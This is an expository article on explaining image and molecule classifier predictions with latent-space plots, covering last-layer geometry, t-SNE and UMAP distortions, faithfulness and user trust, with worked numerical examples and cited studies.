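# Explaining classifier decisions with plots of latent space, and whether people understand them

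## What a latent-space plot of a prediction shows

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or molecules, into a fixed set of classes using a rule learned from examples. It computes the class label in several steps, each of which produces a list of numbers that means little to people. A latent-space plot uses these lists to draw each input as a dot on a plane. Inputs with similar lists should lie close together, and colour marks the class. Engineers use these plots to inspect a network as a whole and to explain a single decision by showing where that input's dot lies among the others. How much the dot's position explains depends on how the network arrives at its label.

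### From input to label

Each layer of a classifier takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and adds a constant (the bias) to each sum. It then usually applies a simple function to the results, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The next layer does the same with the new list. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the classifier labels most of the training examples correctly.

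An input's latent vector at a given layer is the list of numbers the layer produces for that input. A layer with 64 units produces 64 numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in a 64-dimensional space, the layer's latent space. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, treat the latent vector as a learned alternative representation of the input. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), who built a plotting tool for chemists, explain in *LatentFlow* that each layer has its own latent space and that the same molecules can be arranged differently in each. The last hidden layer's latent space is the most important for explaining a label, because the network turns that layer's latent vector directly into class scores.

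A very small network can illustrate this last step. It has three classes, A, B and C, and a last hidden layer of three units. For one input, these units' values form the latent vector h = (1.5, 1, 4). Each class has one weight per unit and no bias. Multiplying each unit's value by the class's weight for that unit, then adding the products, gives the class's raw score, or logit.

| Class | Weights | Weighted sum | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
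|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 1) | 2×1.5 + 0×1 + 1×4 | 7 | 1,097 | 0.259 |
| B | (0, 1, 1) | 0×1.5 + 1×1 + 1×4 | 5 | 148 | 0.035 |
| C | (0, 0, 2) | 0×1.5 + 0×1 + 2×4 | 8 | 2,981 | 0.705 |

The last column comes from the softmax function, which divides each exponential by the sum of all three:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), where z_k is the logit of class k.

The label is C because C has the largest logit, 8. Softmax doesn't change the label, since it keeps the classes in the same order. The ratio between two classes' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. C's logit is one higher than A's, so C is about 2.7 times as probable, and the ratio would be the same if the logits were 108 and 107. A classifier with two classes often has a single logit, which a related function, the sigmoid, turns into a probability.

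So the last step can be fully explained without a plot. C won because the third unit is 4 and counts double for C. The first unit favours A, but not by enough, and the second doesn't affect the choice between A and C because both classes give it a weight of 0. But nobody can tell from this what a 4 on the third unit means. A plot avoids this problem by comparing the input with other inputs instead of interpreting the numbers.

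### What the other dots add

To draw the plot, researchers run many inputs through the network, record their latent vectors, and apply a projection, a method of placing high-dimensional points on a plane that is meant to preserve their structure. The crudest projection keeps two of each vector's numbers and drops the rest. Most current plots use t-SNE or UMAP, which are designed to keep each point close to its near neighbours. Rauber and colleagues took 2,000 test images from each of three standard collections, projected their latent vectors with t-SNE, coloured the dots by true class, and marked the classifier's errors with triangles. The projection does not use the class labels, so any separation between the colours must come from the vectors.

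If the dot for the example input lies deep among the C's, its position is only weak evidence about the rule behind the label. On handwritten digits, Rauber and colleagues found that after training, an average of 98.36% of a dot's six nearest neighbours shared its class, and the classifier labelled 99.15% of those images correctly. But the average share of same-class neighbours was already 83.78% before training, when the weights were still random, and 89.12% for the raw pixels. Images of the same digit land together whether or not the network has learned anything, because they look alike.

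A dot where two colours meet suggests a close call, meaning that a slightly different input would have received a different label. This tends to be true. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network classified 78.7% of the images correctly, and most of its errors lay in a central zone where the colours mixed. Readers usually have to imagine the border themselves. Webb, Lei and colleagues (2018) drew one in *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network*, for a network that told two types of white blood cell apart with 95% accuracy. They gave each position on the plane the most common class among its three nearest dots, then smoothed the line. Such a border summarises the dots, and a dot's distance from it need not match the classifier's own margin, which in the small example is the one point between C and A. Webb and colleagues also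 scaled each dot by the certainty of its classification, which restores some of that information.

Dots that lie among another class's points give the most persuasive explanations, because their neighbours suggest a cause for the mistake. In a collection of house-number photographs, Rauber and colleagues found a 9 next to a cluster of dark 2s on light backgrounds. A dark border at the right of the image made the 9 resemble a malformed 2. A stray dot is a likely error if colour shows the true class, but if colour shows the predicted class, it is a dot whose label differs from its neighbours' labels. For example, Rauber and colleagues found two 7s beside the 1s, although the network had labelled both correctly. They took this as a possible sign of overfitting, in which the last layer fits these particular training images despite where the representation places them. The projection may equally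 have misplaced the two dots. An apparent error can also come from the data. Their better network got only two training images wrong in this plot, and one of them had an incorrect label.

A dot far from all the others seems to mean that the input is unlike the rest and that its label is little better than a guess. *Coloring the Black Box* (2019), which plotted the hidden activity of two image classifiers, supports this by linking wrong classifications to uncommon patterns of activity. But a softmax classifier has no way to express that an input is unfamiliar. If the example vector is multiplied by ten, to (15, 10, 40), the logits become 70, 50 and 80. The dot may now lie far from all the others, yet C has a probability above 0.9999. Duch (2018), in *Coloring black boxes*, worked with networks whose outputs need not sum to one. In those networks, an input that the network fails to recognise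 can score low for every class, which puts it in a separate corner of a two-class plot. Softmax outputs cannot fall in that corner, so a dot's distance from the others may be a good reason to doubt its label, but the stated probability does not reflect it.

### One prediction or the whole model

The same plot can also be used to survey the data, and its best-documented successes come from this use. In the house-number plots, each digit formed two clusters instead of one. Rauber and colleagues found that one cluster contained dark digits on light backgrounds and the other contained light digits on dark backgrounds. They concluded that the network had learned a distinction irrelevant to the task, so they reduced the images to their edges and trained again. Accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for the simpler of their two networks and by 0.65 for the other.

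That discovery relied on hundreds of dots and would have held even if quite a few had been misplaced, whereas an explanation of one prediction relies on a single dot and a handful of neighbours. Rauber and colleagues themselves urge care when drawing conclusions from small sets of points. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems in the field, also distinguishes understanding why a model made a single prediction from understanding the model as an object, and suggests that the two may draw on different abilities. Plots have helped engineers survey their networks, but that is therefore not yet evidence that a plot can justify a label to the person the label affects.

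### Faithfulness, understanding and trust

An explanation's faithfulness has little to do with its plausibility. Faithfulness is how far the explanation agrees with what the classifier actually computes, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending along with an interpretation of it, and who believes that the interpretation reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that an interpretation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Latent-space plots can mislead people in this way because well-separated coloured clusters look convincing whatever produced them.

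Faithfulness is also hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers can assess it only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results on different models and tasks. Faithfulness is easier to check for plots of the last hidden layer than for most explanations, because the computation that remains after that layer is short enough to write out in a table and compare with the plot.

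Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, define an explanation as information that contributes to the understanding of someone who represents a particular group, in a particular context and with a particular goal. By this definition, the same plot may explain a prediction to the classifier's engineer but not to a patient. Buschmeier (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, distinguishes comprehension, or knowing that something is so, from enabledness, or knowing how to do or decide something. A person who can say that a dot lies between the A's and the C's has some comprehension. A forward simulation test requires more, because people must use the explanation to predict the classifier's output.

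*Adjust for Trust* (2025) follows Lee and See, for whom trusting a person or a machine means believing that it will further one's own aims. The paper distinguishes this belief from reliance, which is observable behaviour. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that the two can differ. A questionnaire captures only the belief. More trust is not always better. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) defines overtrust as confidence that a system does not merit, and undertrust as the rejection of a reliable system. Appropriate trust means following the classifier when it is right and not when it is wrong. A plot that makes every label look well founded would raise trust but make it less appropriate.

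### Three gaps

Between the network's computation and a reader's conclusion there are three places where a plot can go wrong.

One gap is between the plot and the latent vectors. A projection that keeps only the last two numbers puts the example input, (1.5, 1, 4), and a second input, (2.5, 1, 4), at the same point, (1, 4), although the second input has logits 9, 5 and 8 and the label A. Real projections are more sophisticated, but they have to discard far more. In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* (1997), Bullinaria examined a network with 300 hidden units that turned written English words into sounds. He applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most, and the best two directions captured only about 17% of the variance. Modern methods have other problems. According to *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear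 Projections with Ensembles* (2026), clusters and outliers can change between runs on some data, while on other data the plot stays stable but reproduces noise, and ordinary scatterplots show neither problem.

Even a plot that shows the distances between latent vectors exactly may not show which inputs get the same label. If we add a third input at (1.5, 3, 4), all three inputs have a 4 on the third unit, so a flat plot of the first two units shows the distances among them exactly. The input with label A is at a distance of 1 from the example. The new input is at a distance of 2, but its logits are 7, 7 and 8, so its label is C, like the example's. The example's nearest neighbour has a different label because the classifier uses weighted sums, not distances between latent vectors.

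Bullinaria saw the same thing in his reading network. The network pronounced every training word correctly, yet cluster analysis grouped "give" with "gibe" and "pint" with "tint", as if the network had not learned the irregular pronunciations of "give" and "pint". He observed that principal component analysis and similar methods ignore the output weights, so they treat units that hardly affect the result the same as units that matter to it.

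Finally, readers can misinterpret the plot, and even experts do. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reviewed how researchers in four fields use projections and found that they often chose methods unsuited to their task. Many also disregarded published advice not to interpret the distances between clusters on nonlinear plots. There is little reason to assume that lay readers will do better without help.

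### From hidden units to routine use

The practice is about as old as the training methods behind today's networks. Bullinaria traces it to cluster analyses of hidden units by Sejnowski and Rosenberg in 1987, for a network that read text aloud, and by Elman in 1990, for one that predicted sentences. These researchers wanted to know what a network had learned in general. Duch, in a paper first presented in 2003, also considered individual cases. He plotted a classifier's outputs for its training data, which included wines from three grape varieties, and proposed plotting each new case among these known cases so that a user could judge how reliable its classification was. He saw no reason not to always show such a plot with a network's output. As late as 2017, Rauber and colleagues wrote that machine-learning papers used projections of hidden layers mainly as illustrations. In 2026, Liu and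 colleagues described projected scatterplots as the dominant way of showing latent spaces. They added that even where molecules form clear clusters, it is often unclear which aspects of their structure are responsible.

Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) present a typical plot of this kind in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*. Astronomers look for exploding stars by subtracting an old image of the sky from a new one, but most of what remains is "bogus", caused by misalignment, cosmic rays or bad pixels. The classifier labels cutouts of 30 by 30 pixels as real or bogus. To make the plot, the team recorded the latent vectors of the last hidden layer, which has 64 units, and projected them with UMAP. They tried 20 combinations of settings and picked one for how well it spread the dots out, which they describe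 as a visual convenience, not a measure of quality. Colours mark correct detections, correct rejections, false alarms and misses. Sample images beside the plot show what sort of cutout lies where, but the team placed them by hand and their positions are approximate.

In the plot by Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues, real and bogus detections form two broad regions, and most of the errors lie where these meet. Within the bogus region, they find areas dominated by particular faults, such as the paired bright and dark spots that misalignment causes. They warn against reading much into large distances and rightly call the plot a qualitative complement to their measurements.

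Explaining a single dot with the plot takes even more care, because the training data label every detection from the survey as bogus, including genuine events, so an apparent false alarm may be a mislabeled real star. The plotted vectors also come from only the first of two networks, whereas the team's best-calibrated probabilities average both. The team writes that the plot lets users understand which patterns the model identifies within a class. It supports this claim with the plot and its sample images but reports no test with users.

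## Plots that are exact for the last layer

The logits are a linear function of the last hidden layer's output, the latent vector, so a given change to that vector changes the logits by the same amounts wherever the vector started. With two or three classes, a two-dimensional plot can therefore show everything in the latent vector that affects the label. With more classes, it usually can't unless engineers design the network to allow it.

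### Two classes on one axis

In the small example network, class A has the weights (2, 0, 1) and class B has (0, 1, 1). Which of them gets the higher logit depends on one subtraction:

z_A − z_B = (w_A − w_B) · h + (b_A − b_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the weights, b_A and b_B are the biases (both zero in the example), and the dot stands for the weighted sum. The weight difference is (2, −1, 0). For the input h = (1.5, 1, 4) the formula gives 2×1.5 − 1×1 + 0×4 = 2, which is A's 7 minus B's 5.

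The latent vectors for which the result is zero make up the border between A and B, a flat surface at right angles to w_A − w_B. A step of length 1 straight away from this border changes the logit difference by the length, or norm, of w_A − w_B, which is √(2² + 1²) = 2.236. An input's distance from the border is therefore

d = (z_A − z_B) / ‖w_A − w_B‖ = 2 / 2.236 = 0.89,

with a positive sign on A's side. The plot places each input at its d on the horizontal axis, and the border becomes a vertical line at zero. The vertical axis can show any direction at right angles to the horizontal one, because moving that way does not affect the comparison between A and B. This border is the classifier's own, whereas Webb and colleagues had to infer theirs from the dots.

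The example input lies 0.89 on A's side of B, although its label is C because of the third unit, which this axis cannot show. A and B both give that unit a weight of 1, so it raises their logits equally and cancels out of the difference, while C gives it a weight of 2. If the third unit dropped from 4 to 2, the logits for A, B and C would be 5, 3 and 4, and the label would change to A, but the input's position on the axis would not change.

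The same formula puts the example 0.45 from the border between C and A, and 2.12 from the border between C and B. The smallest change that removes C's lead therefore moves the latent vector to (1.9, 1, 3.8), where A and C tie at 7.6. In a linear classifier, each class occupies a region with flat sides, and the smallest change leads straight to the nearest side. *DeepFool* (2015) starts from this geometry and presents an algorithm for finding the smallest change to an input that alters its label.

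### Three classes on a plane

With three classes, two logit differences are enough to determine the prediction. If the horizontal axis is A's logit minus C's and the vertical axis is B's minus C's, the example is a dot at (−1, −3). The classifier predicts C where both coordinates are negative, A where the horizontal coordinate is positive and larger than the vertical one, and B where the vertical coordinate is positive and larger than the horizontal one. A's logit minus B's is the horizontal coordinate minus the vertical one, here −1 − (−3) = 2, so it doesn't need a third axis. The probabilities can also be calculated from the dot's position. C's is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻³) = 0.705, the same as in the full calculation.

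The plot reduces three latent coordinates to two, so it loses a vector's position along the direction (1, 2, 2). Adding (1, 2, 2) to a latent vector raises all three logits by 4, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding it to the example's vector gives (2.5, 3, 6), with logits 11, 9 and 12. The two vectors are 3 apart in latent space but are plotted as the same dot. This is harmless for explaining a label, because deleting the unplotted direction would not change any label.

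Distances on this plot can differ from those in latent space because each axis has its own scale. The dot is 1 away from A's region on the plot, but the latent vector is only 0.45 away from it. Using two perpendicular axes of unit length in the same plane gives the true distances. The dot then lies at (−0.45, −2.09), and the borders have different angles.

The same reasoning works for any number of classes, K. If we know how much each of the other K − 1 logits differs from the logit of one reference class, we can find every remaining difference by subtraction. All logit differences therefore depend on at most K − 1 directions in latent space, however many units the last hidden layer has. Ten classes can need nine directions, and a thousand classes can need 999. Fewer are needed if the layer has fewer than K − 1 units or if the differences between the classes' weight vectors are linearly dependent.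 Duch made the corresponding point that probabilities sum to one, so only K − 1 of them are independent.

### More classes than a plane can hold

One way to plot many classes is to take three at a time. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, did this for ordinary image classifiers, including one for ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes. They chose three classes, took the plane through the classes' weight vectors (with the biases included as an extra entry), and projected the latent vectors of images from those classes perpendicularly onto it. The differences between the weight vectors lie in this plane, so the plot preserves all three logit differences exactly.

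Müller and colleagues interpret each weight vector as a template for its class, and the logit as a measure of how close the input is to that template. This holds exactly only if all the templates are the same length, which they say is usually roughly true. It isn't true in the small network. The latent vector (1.5, 1, 2.75) is closer to C's weights than to A's, but its logits for A, B and C are 5.75, 3.75 and 5.5, so its label is A. Readers who judge such a plot by the nearest template can get the label wrong near a border, even though the plot contains no error.

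The team used the plots to study label smoothing, a technique that trains the network to give slightly less than full certainty to the correct class. The images formed broad clusters without smoothing and tight clusters at the corners of a regular triangle with it. Accuracy hardly changed: 86.8% without smoothing and 86.7% with it on CIFAR-10, and 80.9% either way on ImageNet. Tight clusters are therefore poor evidence of a better classifier, even in an undistorted plot. They can also mean that the network has discarded information. When the team plotted two breeds of poodle with a fish, the tench, the network trained without smoothing showed a continuous range between the poodles and the fish, so the plot showed how similar a particular poodle was to a tench. Smoothing almost erased these differences.

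*MaxSup* (2025) uses the same kind of plane to promote an alternative to label smoothing, and links the clearer separation in its plots to better classification. But the network trained with label smoothing often confused some of the plotted classes. Choosing classes by one network's errors favors the other network, and the plots leave out the rest of the 1,000 classes.

A three-class plane also can't show when a fourth class wins, so a dot deep in the tench region may belong to an image that the network labels as something else. To explain one prediction, it makes sense to use the three classes with the highest logits, since the label is then always among them. But different inputs then get different planes. There are 120 possible planes for ten classes and about 166 million for a thousand.

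Duch instead put all the classes into one plot by giving each a corner of a regular polygon. If the outputs sum to one, each input lies at the average of the corners, weighted by its probabilities. For three classes this is exact, because every position in the triangle corresponds to one set of probabilities. With four classes it is not, because an input split evenly between two opposite corners of the square lands in the centre, and so does one split evenly between the other two. Duch acknowledged that the projection loses information but found it useful for comparing networks. In a test with three wine varieties, two networks each made a single error on the training data. When he added slight noise to the data, the plots showed a difference that accuracy figures would have hidden. One network was more likely to confuse the first variety with the second, and the other was more likely to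 confuse the second with the third.

Animation can show more directions. *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (2020) applies the grand tour, a classic technique that gradually rotates the data until every possible two-dimensional view has appeared. Unlike t-SNE and UMAP, the grand tour is linear, so each frame shows two directions faithfully and omits the others. *dtour* (2026) combines such tours with manual steering in one interface and can handle millions of points. With ten classes, though, nine directions matter and each frame may omit seven of them, so viewers have to combine the frames from memory.

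### Networks with a two-number latent vector

Engineers can also design the network to reduce each image to a point on a plane before classifying it. Nellas, Tasoulis and colleagues (2022), in *Supervised Dimensionality Reduction and Image Classification Utilizing Convolutional Autoencoders*, trained a network that compresses each image into a short latent vector. One branch predicts the class from this vector, and another, the decoder, rebuilds the image. For each batch of images, training first reduces the error in the rebuilt images and then the error in the labels. If the latent vector has only two numbers, they can serve directly as the dot's coordinates, without projection. To draw the borders between classes, the team ran the classifier on a grid of positions and coloured each by its predicted class.

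This plot is also complete, because the label depends only on the two plotted numbers. Unlike in the three-class plane, three more layers lie between those numbers and the label, so the plane is not the last hidden layer, and no simple formula converts a dot's distance from a border into a logit difference. Nellas and colleagues still found that the borders were almost straight.

Their results suggest when compressing to two numbers lowers accuracy. They compared the two-number version with a version that has one number per class and with a plain network of the same design without the decoder. They also labelled each test image by its three nearest training dots on the plane.

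| Images | Classes | Two numbers | One number per class | Plain network | Three nearest dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 97.51% | 98.71% | 98.69% | 97.85% |
| Clothing | 10 | 89.59% | 91.17% | 91.35% | 92.45% |
| Brain tumours | 3 | 95.75% | 95.10% | 95.43% | 96.24% |
| CT scans for COVID-19 | 2 | 94.36% | 94.36% | 93.96% | 96.57% |

With ten classes, the plane lowers accuracy by 1.2 points on digits and 1.8 on clothing. On digits, this almost doubles the error rate, from 1.31% to 2.49%. With two or three classes, accuracy does not visibly drop. This fits the K − 1 result, since these tasks need at most two directions in the last step. The apparent gains on the medical images are too small to treat as improvements, as each amounts to about two test images.

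The last column matters for explanation because, if the three nearest dots decide the label, they are the reason for it, not just indirect evidence. On all four data sets, this rule was more accurate than the network's own classifier on the same plane. But the medical figures may be too high. The tumour images are slices from only 233 patients, and the team split them at random, so a test image's nearest neighbour could be another slice of the same tumour.

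### Fixed corners and class centres

*Calibrated simplex-mapping classification* (Heese, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) sets the layout before training the model. It places K classes at the corners of a simplex, which generalizes the triangle and tetrahedron to any number of dimensions, in a space of K − 1 dimensions. Three classes divide a plane into three equal sectors. Each training example gets a target position in its own class's sector. The target is deeper in the sector if the example is closer to others of its class and farther from other classes. A regression model, which predicts numbers instead of classes, then learns to map any input to a position. The predicted label is the class with the nearest corner.

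On five small data sets, with 50 to 2,000 training examples, this arrangement was 90.2% to 97.7% accurate, and never more than 0.1 points below the best of three standard classifiers. On ten kinds of clothing, it reached 87.4%, or 88.0% with a measure of similarity suited to images. The two-number network reached 89.59%, but Heese and colleagues used a much simpler network without convolutions, so the simplex may not be the reason for the gap. With ten classes, the simplex also has nine dimensions, so it can't be drawn directly on a page.

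Their three-class example shows that such a plot can both help and mislead. They trained on 25 measurements of alcohols and tested on 100. In the training plot, classes 1 and 2 lay far apart and class 3 lay closer to both, which correctly suggested that the confusion would involve class 3. All 18 test errors did. But the method uses the true labels to place every training dot in the correct sector, so a reader could not have told from that plot that the classifier would get 12 of the 20 test cases in class 2 wrong. The plot of test inputs does show these errors. Even there, a dot's position determines only the predicted label. The probabilities also depend on how uncertain the regression model is about the position, which a single dot doesn't show.

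A generative classifier also assigns each class a place in latent space, but learns where to put it. It estimates how probable the image is under each class and picks the class for which this is highest, whereas an ordinary classifier estimates how probable each class is given the image. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues, 2020) builds one for ImageNet with an invertible network, which turns the 150,528 numbers of an image into a latent vector of the same length, from which the image can be recovered. The model represents each class as latent vectors scattered equally in all directions around a centre. If all classes are equally common, it picks the class whose centre is nearest to the image's latent vector.

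The last step is also linear when it compares squared distances to class centres. Each squared distance includes the squared length of the latent vector, which is the same for every class and cancels when one distance is subtracted from another. The difference is a weighted sum of the latent coordinates plus a constant, as in an ordinary last layer.

Mackowiak and colleagues plot a prediction as a dot. The horizontal axis runs through the centres of the two most probable classes, and the vertical axis gives the input's distance from this line within the space spanned by the centres of the five most probable classes. Circles show where 90% of each class should fall. If the dot is halfway between the two centres, the choice between those classes is close. If it is also far above both circles, the input resembles neither class. Softmax probabilities cannot distinguish this case from a genuine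 tie. The plot combines several directions into one height and omits those outside the five-class space, so an input can be unusual in ways that don't move its dot.

The team also made a flat plot that is exact for ten ImageNet classes. They forced the centres of these classes onto a plane and trained the already trained model further. An input's distance from the plane adds the same amount to its squared distance from every centre, so only its position within the plane affects the label. Each class occupies the polygon of positions nearest to its centre. This model reached 90% accuracy on the ten classes, but the team doesn't report accuracy on the same classes without the constraint, so the constraint's effect on accuracy is unknown.

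The full model was less accurate than ResNet-50, a standard network of similar design, and needed about twice the computation. It classified between 67.30% and 76.27% of the ImageNet test images correctly, depending on how strongly training favoured correct labels over modelling the images themselves, compared with 77.40% for ResNet-50. The most accurate version was only about one point behind, but it lost a major advantage of the approach, the ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs. It scored 44 at telling corrupted images from normal ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A version that scored 74 classified only 71.73% of the images correctly, almost six points below ResNet-50.

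Even with class centres, being closer to a centre doesn't always mean the classifier is more confident. Mackowiak and colleagues point out that confidence depends on the difference between squared distances, so it can be highest well beyond a class's centre, on the side away from the other classes. A dot there looks like an outlier, even though the classifier is nearly certain of its label.

### What the earlier layers did

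An exact plot of the last layer doesn't explain how the earlier layers produced the latent vector. In the example, it doesn't show what caused the 4 on the third unit. A network that recognised cows by the grass behind them could still have an exact plot. These plots show only which classes were contenders for the label and by how much the chosen class won. They show this completely, because the earlier layers can affect the label only through the latent vector.

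Changing the input and watching the dot move reveals more about the network. In one of Duch's wine networks, all the training examples lay in the corners of the triangle, as far from any border as the plot allows. After he added 5% noise to the measurements, some of them moved onto the lines between the corners and the centre. The original plot of the last layer had not shown how sensitive the earlier layers were. Mackowiak and colleagues used deliberate attacks, altering photographs step by step until the model labelled them as a harvestman, a relative of spiders. They drew each photograph's path across the borders of the ten-class plane.

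Their model's output can also be divided exactly among regions of the image. Just before the final step, the model's features form a 7 by 7 grid, and the squared distance to a class centre is a sum over these 49 positions. The team could therefore draw heatmaps whose values add up exactly to the logarithm of a class's probability. In one photograph, the bird's head was evidence for a limpkin, while its feathers were more typical of an eagle or a vulture. Ordinary heatmap methods approximate the network's reasoning after the fact, whereas these values are parts of the output itself. The heatmaps still don't show which feature of the head mattered, and each position depends on a larger patch of the image around it.

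Some information never reaches the last layer. *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (2021) plotted successive layers of image classifiers and found that the classes became more orderly from layer to layer, while differences within a class could fade or disappear. Finding out whether a network ever distinguished two kinds of the same object therefore requires plotting an earlier layer, where the remaining computation is not linear and the K − 1 result does not apply.

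## Neighbourhood maps: t-SNE and UMAP

When a two-dimensional plot can't preserve everything that affects the label, researchers usually draw one anyway, using t-SNE or UMAP. Both are designed to keep neighbouring points together, but they don't preserve directions or distances, so the plot has no fixed scale.

### How t-SNE places the dots

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, in 2008. It begins by turning the distances between latent vectors into probabilities. For an input i, the probability of picking input j as its neighbour is

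p(j|i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²)

Here x_i is the latent vector of input i, and σ_i is a width that sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. This is the softmax function again, with negative scaled squared distances in place of the logits.

Each input i has its own width, σ_i. The user chooses one perplexity for the whole map, which is roughly how many neighbours each input should have. The program adjusts each σ_i until 2^H(i) equals the perplexity, where H(i) = −Σ_j p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is the entropy of the probabilities. If ten neighbours were equally likely and all other inputs had probability zero, the perplexity would be 10. An input in a sparse region gets a larger width than one in a crowded region, so both have about the same effective number of neighbours.

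Because the widths differ, p(j|i) and p(i|j) usually differ. With n inputs, t-SNE combines them as p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / (2n), which makes the values for all pairs sum to one.

On the plane, t-SNE computes a matching set of probabilities from the positions y_i of the dots:

q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹

This formula comes from Student's t-distribution, which gives the method its "t". It falls off much more slowly than the exponential. Under exp(−d²), two dots have a similarity of 0.01 when they are 2.1 apart, but under 1/(1 + d²) they must be almost 10 apart. A plane has far less room around each point than a 64-dimensional space, so moderately different inputs would tend to crowd together. The slower fall lets them spread out and also widens the gaps between groups.

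Finally, t-SNE moves the dots to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities, which it measures by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_{i≠j} p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

The divergence is zero if the two sets are identical. The program lowers it by gradient descent, a long series of small steps. A pair of dots moves together if its p_ij is larger than its q_ij and apart if it is smaller. The program stops when no small step lowers the divergence further, which may not be at the best arrangement. Each term in the sum is weighted by p_ij, so two inputs that are far apart in latent space add almost nothing to the sum, wherever their dots lie. Only the requirement that the q's sum to one keeps such dots apart, and it doesn't fix how far.

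### What UMAP does differently

UMAP, or Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection, dates from 2018. It also moves dots until their similarities on the plane resemble those in latent space, but it computes latent similarities only between each input and its k nearest neighbours, 15 by default:

μ(i→j) = exp(−(d(x_i, x_j) − d_i) / σ_i)

Here d_i is the distance from input i to its nearest neighbour. Subtracting it gives the nearest neighbour a similarity of 1, however far away it is. UMAP chooses σ_i so that the similarities to the k nearest neighbours sum to log₂ k, and sets the similarity to every other input to zero. It then combines the similarities in the two directions as μ_ij = μ(i→j) + μ(j→i) − μ(i→j) μ(j→i). On the plane, the similarity ν_ij of two dots is 1 / (1 + a d^(2b)), where d is the distance between them and the constants a and b set the shape of the curve.

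Instead of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, UMAP's published goal is to minimise a cross-entropy, summed over all pairs:

−Σ [μ_ij log ν_ij + (1 − μ_ij) log(1 − ν_ij)]

The first part pulls neighbours together and the second pushes other pairs apart. Going through all pairs would take too long, so the program samples pairs of neighbours, pulls each pair together, and pushes one of the two dots away from a few randomly chosen others (five by default).

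This shortcut changes what UMAP optimises. In *On UMAP's true loss function*, Damrich and Hamprecht (2021) found that it makes the repulsion far weaker than the published formula implies. On roundworm cell data, the repulsion between two dots should have had an average weight of 0.9999, but its largest actual weight was 0.0043. For a pair with latent similarity μ and repulsion weight w, the best similarity on the plane is μ / (μ + w) instead of μ. If w is 0.0043, a pair with a latent similarity of 1 should have a similarity of 0.996 on the plane, and a pair with a latent similarity of 0.1 should have 0.96. UMAP therefore draws an input's weakest neighbours almost as close as its strongest.

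Damrich and Hamprecht tested this by inverting the similarities, so that the farthest of an input's 30 neighbours counted most and the nearest counted least. The map looked much the same, and they thought it was possibly better. So UMAP mostly preserves which inputs are among each other's nearest neighbours, and hardly anything about how near they are. In another test, they gave UMAP 1,000 points that already formed a ring on a plane. Although UMAP started from the correct layout, it thinned the ring almost to a line.

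UMAP has a reputation for keeping the large-scale layout of the data better than t-SNE. Dmitry Kobak and George Linderman attribute this to UMAP's more informative starting positions. They showed that t-SNE captures more of the layout when its starting positions are chosen in a similar way.

### Adding a new input

t-SNE and UMAP optimise the positions of the dots directly, so neither produces a formula that turns a latent vector into a position. To explain a new prediction, an engineer has to find another way to add its dot to the map.

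Running the method again with a new input included adds it to the map, but all the other dots may move. UMAP's standard software can instead keep the old dots where they are. It starts the new dot at a weighted average of the positions of its nearest training inputs, then adjusts only that dot. Later versions of t-SNE offer similar procedures, but the original does not. Parametric UMAP trains a neural network to compute positions from latent vectors, so it can place a new input immediately.

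All three give every input a place on the map, so an input unlike anything in the training data can end up looking ordinary. It still has nearest neighbours, and if the old dots are fixed, its dot starts among its neighbours' dots.

### Clusters that look stronger than they are

t-SNE discards information about distance, and can give an input the same neighbour probabilities whether its neighbours are near or far. Suppose an input has only two possible neighbours, at squared distances of 1 and 2, and 2σ² is 1, so the exponent is minus the squared distance. The exponentials are 0.368 and 0.135, which gives neighbour probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Now suppose the squared distances are 101 and 102. Both exponentials shrink by the same factor, e⁻¹⁰⁰, which cancels when t-SNE divides by their sum, so the probabilities are again 0.73 and 0.27.

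| Squared distances | Distances | How much farther the second neighbour is | Neighbour probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 1.41 | 41% | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| 101 and 102 | 10.05 and 10.10 | 0.5% | 0.73 and 0.27 |

One neighbour is clearly closer than the other in the first case, while the two are almost equally far away in the second. Adjusting the width doesn't help, because the perplexity is 1.79 in both cases and the program would set the same width. The later steps use only the probabilities, so they can't recover the difference.

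Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that adding the same constant to every squared distance in a data set leaves the set of possible t-SNE maps unchanged. Multiplying all the distances by a constant doesn't change it either.

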